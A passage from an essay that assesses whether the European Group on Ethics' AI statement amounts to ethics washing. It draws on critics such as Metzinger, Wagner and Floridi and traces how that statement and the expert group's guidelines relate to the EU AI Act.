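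Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, asked how principles can influence government policy, a question closer to the EGE's purpose. Her answer is mostly about how to write them. She says drafters should first study the technology, the public's concerns and existing law. They should then include many kinds of people and consult outsiders before, during and after drafting. Finally, they should supply tools for putting the principles into effect, such as testing protocols and audit trails.

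She again takes the High-Level Expert Group as her model. It asked for public comments on a draft and later tested its assessment list through surveys and 50 day-long interviews with companies. By this standard the EGE's statement is a beginning. The EGE surveyed existing initiatives and called for a wide public debate, but it reported no consultation on its own text and supplied no tools.

As evidence that the method works, Stix notes that the Commission based its first plans for legal obligations for high-risk AI on the expert group's seven requirements. This is one case, chosen because it succeeded. The Commission had also appointed the group to write those guidelines, so the group's influence may have come more from that position than from its consultations and tools.

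## Whether the charge of ethics washing fits the statement

The High-Level Expert Group, which Stix took as her model, is also the critics' best-known example of ethics washing. One of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, made the accusation. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) published its statement a year before the expert group's guidelines and had different members, so whether its statement deserves the same accusation is a separate question.

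### What counts as ethics washing

Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The definition appears in his slides for a March 2019 panel, published by the European Parliament (2019), and it requires intent. If a start-up sincerely adopts a code of ethics and its engineers ignore it, the code is ineffective, but the start-up has not engaged in ethics washing.

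The term "ethics washing" usually covers two practices that Floridi (2019) distinguished in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*. "Bluewashing", his digital version of greenwashing, means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. "Ethics lobbying" means exploiting ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation. A company that ran dishonest advertisements about fairness but had no interest in influencing legislation would be engaged only in bluewashing.

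Other definitions put less weight on motive. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, describe misleading communication that has no substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it, or that involves no ethicists. The EGE's statement clearly falls outside this definition, since it argues at length about autonomy and its rapporteur was a professor of ethics. But the definition is easy to avoid, because a company can hire an ethicist and still lobby against regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies the label where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. This fits the statement better, because the EGE's principles bound nobody, although any gain in reputation would have been the Commission's.

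### Two meanings of ethics shopping

The EGE warned of "ethics shopping", by which it meant moving AI work to places with lower standards. Wagner (2018) took up the term within months in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, writing that the EGE saw a danger of ethics shopping in the European Commission's approach. But the EGE was complaining about uncoordinated regulation in general, and the Commission document Wagner was discussing came out in April 2018, after the statement. Wagner himself worried that there were many ethical frameworks and no agreed way to tell the serious ones from the rest.

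Floridi defined this second meaning as choosing and adapting principles from those on offer to justify what one already does. He mentioned relocating research only as "a geographical variation" of this, and did not name the EGE. His definition is still in use, and Loriga (2026), in *The ethics of regulation*, quotes it when describing how the spread of guidelines undermines their purpose.

The two kinds of shopping need different remedies. Suppose a company trains a face recognition system on personal data in a country with weak privacy law, then sells the system in Europe. It has shopped in the EGE's sense, even if it never consulted a list of principles. Floridi calls this export of research and import of its results "ethics dumping". Common rules across borders would help prevent it. A company that adopts the least demanding list of principles has shopped in Floridi's sense, even if it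 moves no work abroad. His remedy is a single authoritative standard, and he thought the expert group's guidelines came closest to one in the EU. The EGE offered its nine principles as a step towards common rules, but they also gave such companies another list to choose from.

### How principles might delay law

As an argument against voluntary principles, the charge has three steps:

1. Voluntary principles cost the organisations that adopt them very little.
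2. They suggest to the public and to legislators that law is unnecessary.
3. Law therefore arrives later, or in a weaker form, than it otherwise would.

To make this ethics washing in Metzinger's sense, somebody also has to intend the result.

There is good evidence for the first step. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, kept an inventory of AI guidelines, and *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of the more than 160 documents had practical enforcement mechanisms. Companies mostly made voluntary commitments, while public bodies mostly made recommendations. Haas and Gießler asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none, and Hagendorff had similar doubts about guidelines from industry. The inventory describes the field in April 2020, a year before the Commission proposed a law on AI. It also measures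 enforcement and not motive, so it cannot distinguish ethics washing from guidelines that were merely ineffective.

For the second step, Wagner gives an example from a conference panel. A member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. The speaker did use ethics to draw attention away from a question of law. But whether a group's principles suggest that law is unnecessary depends on what the group says about law, and the EGE said a lot about it.

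### The EGE's authors and aims

The EGE's unpaid advisers had no product to protect from regulation, which is a reason to doubt a commercial motive. But Müller accuses "some public administrations" of ethics washing, along with businesses and the military, and Wagner thinks governments also treat ethics as the easy alternative to regulating. The Commission could have wanted a substitute for legislation even if its advisers did not.

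The statement's text makes it very unlikely that the advisers wanted to head off legislation. The EGE asked the Commission to review existing law, called for "efficient mechanisms of binding law", and presented its principles as a first step towards guidelines that might serve as a basis for "legislative action".

Critics can point to the closing remarks, where the EGE wanted people to see ethics as a stimulus to innovation and not as a barrier. Similar language soon appeared in EU economic policy. Ulnicane (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, quotes a December 2018 plan in which the Commission and the member states hoped that leading on ethics would become "a competitive advantage for European businesses", and asks whether this makes ethics a tool of business interests. The EGE's remark is also hard to reconcile with its own principles, some of which are barriers and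 ought to be, such as a ban on using people's data without consent. Still, the EGE asks for the law to be examined in the very next paragraph, so the remark reads more like an attempt to win over industry than an offer to leave it alone.

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious ethical frameworks from thin ones. He did not go through the statement point by point, but his criteria are easy to apply to it:

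| Wagner's criterion | The EGE's statement |
|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by everyone with a stake | None reported for its own text, though the EGE called for a wide public debate |
| Independent external oversight | None |
| Transparent reasons for decisions | Detailed on autonomy, brief or absent elsewhere |
| A justified, non-arbitrary list of values | In part: the EGE names the EU Treaties and Charter as its basis but does not explain its selection |
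| Ethics does not replace fundamental rights | Met: the EGE also demands access to justice and redress |
| A clear relation to existing law, including conflicts | In part: systems must comply with data protection rules, but nothing covers conflicts |

By Wagner's criteria, the statement is a rather thin framework. That doesn't show it is ethics washing, because the criteria measure how good a framework is, and a sincere group can produce a thin one.

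Wagner also objected to the EGE's choice of principles. He correctly noted that they included dignity but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. He went too far in calling sustainability "completely unrelated" to fundamental rights, because Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers environmental protection and sustainable development.

His strongest argument is about the Commission's plan to derive ethics guidelines from the Charter. If the rights already exist, he asked, why not simply enforce them? People can go to court over a right but not over a guideline. He feared that the Commission would turn its guidelines into law only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough. This was a fair objection to a plan that relied on voluntary guidelines, but it applies less to the EGE, which had asked for the legal review as well.

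The lack of enforcement remains a problem. In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020) criticise AI ethics in general for being stuck in a principle-based approach that industry can easily manipulate, and they warn that using ethics as a substitute for law invites abuse. As Segerdahl summarises their argument on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, the real strength of ethics lies in constantly renewing our ability to see what is new, and a "law conception of ethics" does not help people think clearly about new situations. They therefore do not propose giving ethics the powers of law. On this view, the EGE did its best work before its list of principles, for example when it objected that trolley problems distract from the design decisions behind a crash. The list uses "must" and "should" as legislation does, but it has no legal force.

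Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warns of the opposite mistake. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) argues that disgust at ethics washing has led critics to trivialise moral philosophy itself by treating it as a communications strategy, a rival to political action, or ivory-tower theorising. She sees it instead as a form of inquiry that helps people evaluate competing policies, including self-regulation. Her warning fits the statement well. Someone who dismissed the statement because technology companies misuse ethics would never consider the EGE's case for human control, whose merits don't depend on what those companies do. But Bietti is defending moral inquiry, and her argument does not excuse a government that commissions such inquiry to put off a decision.

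### The guidelines that Metzinger called ethics washing

Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 seats, half the total. Four members were experts in ethics.

The group had given Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, the job of drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that should be off limits in Europe. They held workshops and came up with several:

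- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens
- automatically identifying individuals by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refer instead to concerns and to tensions between principles.

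The deletion is documented, but the motive is harder to establish. The account comes mostly from Metzinger and from Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, both of whom wanted stricter rules. Pachl said the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had seen to the deletion. Industry was not behind every cut. A section on long-term risks, such as machines that develop consciousness, was removed after two academics, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave the group over it. So in at least one place, sincere disagreement weakened the guidelines by Metzinger's standards.

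Metzinger published his criticism in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the guidelines came out. In the excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and dismisses "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy. He also calls the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. These judgements are compatible, because a document can be better than anything in China or the United States and still help industry gain time.

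None of this automatically applies to the EGE. Companies had no seats in it, and nobody has reported that it deleted red lines under pressure. Metzinger treated the statement as an authority. His slides for the European Parliament quote its passage on ethics shopping and the next sentence, where the EGE warned against letting industry and other narrow groups dominate the debate. The EGE had described this problem a year before Metzinger complained of it in the expert group.

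The two documents also treat rights differently. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) criticises the expert group's draft for reducing fundamental rights to principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". Delacroix and Wagner argue that simplifying human dignity in this way strips it of much of its legal meaning. The EGE had kept dignity as a separate principle. Delacroix and Wagner still see a role for ethics, which they describe as the "critical best friend" of legal regulation.

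### Whether ethics delayed the law

Even if the statement was sincere, the Commission could have used it to delay legislation. The critics' best evidence begins before the EGE wrote the statement. In February 2017, as Ulnicane recounts, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots. The Commission replied that it would develop a broad strategy, including a review of existing law. The strategy came in April 2018 and the voluntary guidelines a year later.

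At one point work on ethics directly displaced work on law. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group was also supposed to recommend how to regulate AI, but interrupted that discussion in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. They point out that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the pause delayed the work by months rather than years. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper with options for binding rules, and in April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

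The white paper did not satisfy the critics. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another philosopher from the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. By then, however, they objected to the content of future regulation and no longer to its absence.

Nobody can know whether the law would have come sooner if the Commission had gone straight to legislation instead of starting with ethics. An earlier law might also have been worse. The Parliament's 2017 resolution suggested a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 200 experts and industry leaders signed an open letter against the idea. The only delay with a clear cause came in July 2026, when the legislators themselves postponed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems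 for reasons unrelated to ethics guidelines.

### The statement and the AI Act

If the purpose of European AI ethics was to prevent binding law, it failed. The AI Act now covers several of the EGE's concerns:

| The EGE's concern | In the AI Act |
|---|---|
| People may mistake a machine for a human being | Article 50: providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
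| Social scoring | Article 5 prohibits it where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Users must be able to step in or switch a system off | Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Safety before release | Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of high-risk systems throughout their life |
| Nudging and manipulation | Article 5 prohibits some harmful techniques, but there is no general right not to be nudged |
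| Weapons | Military uses fall outside the Act |
| Liability for damage | The Act does not settle who pays compensation |

Two of Metzinger's red lines, on scoring citizens and concealed AI, therefore returned as legal rules within about five years, and the Act also restricts some uses of face recognition. *The EU AI Act’s Alignment within the European Union’s Regulatory Framework* (Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia, 2024) lists a separate proposal on liability for damage caused by AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A 2024 directive on defective products covers software and so fills part of the gap.

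The public debate that the EGE wanted has not become part of the law to the same extent. Loriga criticises the Act for concentrating on technical compliance at the expense of public trust, and proposes more ways for the public to take part. Some of the vagueness of the principles also remains in the law. Teodorescu, Sun and Bhatia (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, found that the Act has no measurable standards of fairness and uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

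Enforcement has changed most. The Act created an AI Office within the Commission, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act against providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EGE had asked for binding law but had never suggested anything so specific.

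The similarities between the statement and the Act may have a common origin, so they don't prove that the statement led to the Act. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026) notes that the Act emphasises dignity, freedom, equality and democracy. All four are also in the EU Charter, on which the EGE based its list. The Parliament had named dignity, equality, justice and data protection as the basis for an ethical framework a year before the EGE did.

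Histories of the Act give the statement a small part at most. Göksal and colleagues list three ethical sources for the EU's rules on AI, all by the High-Level Expert Group. Ulnicane leaves the statement out of her chronology of key documents and mentions it only as one of many expert reports that contributed to the discussion. The statement could still have influenced the Act indirectly through the expert group, because the Commission had promised that the group's guidelines would build on it. But the four principles in those guidelines (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) are much closer to Floridi and Cowls's five than to the EGE's nine.

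Better evidence of influence would be an idea in the Act that is distinctive to the EGE. The EGE's most distinctive idea is that no machine is autonomous, but the legislators did not adopt it. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission's strategy of April 2018 had already described AI as acting "with some degree of autonomy", weeks after the EGE called such language a misnomer.
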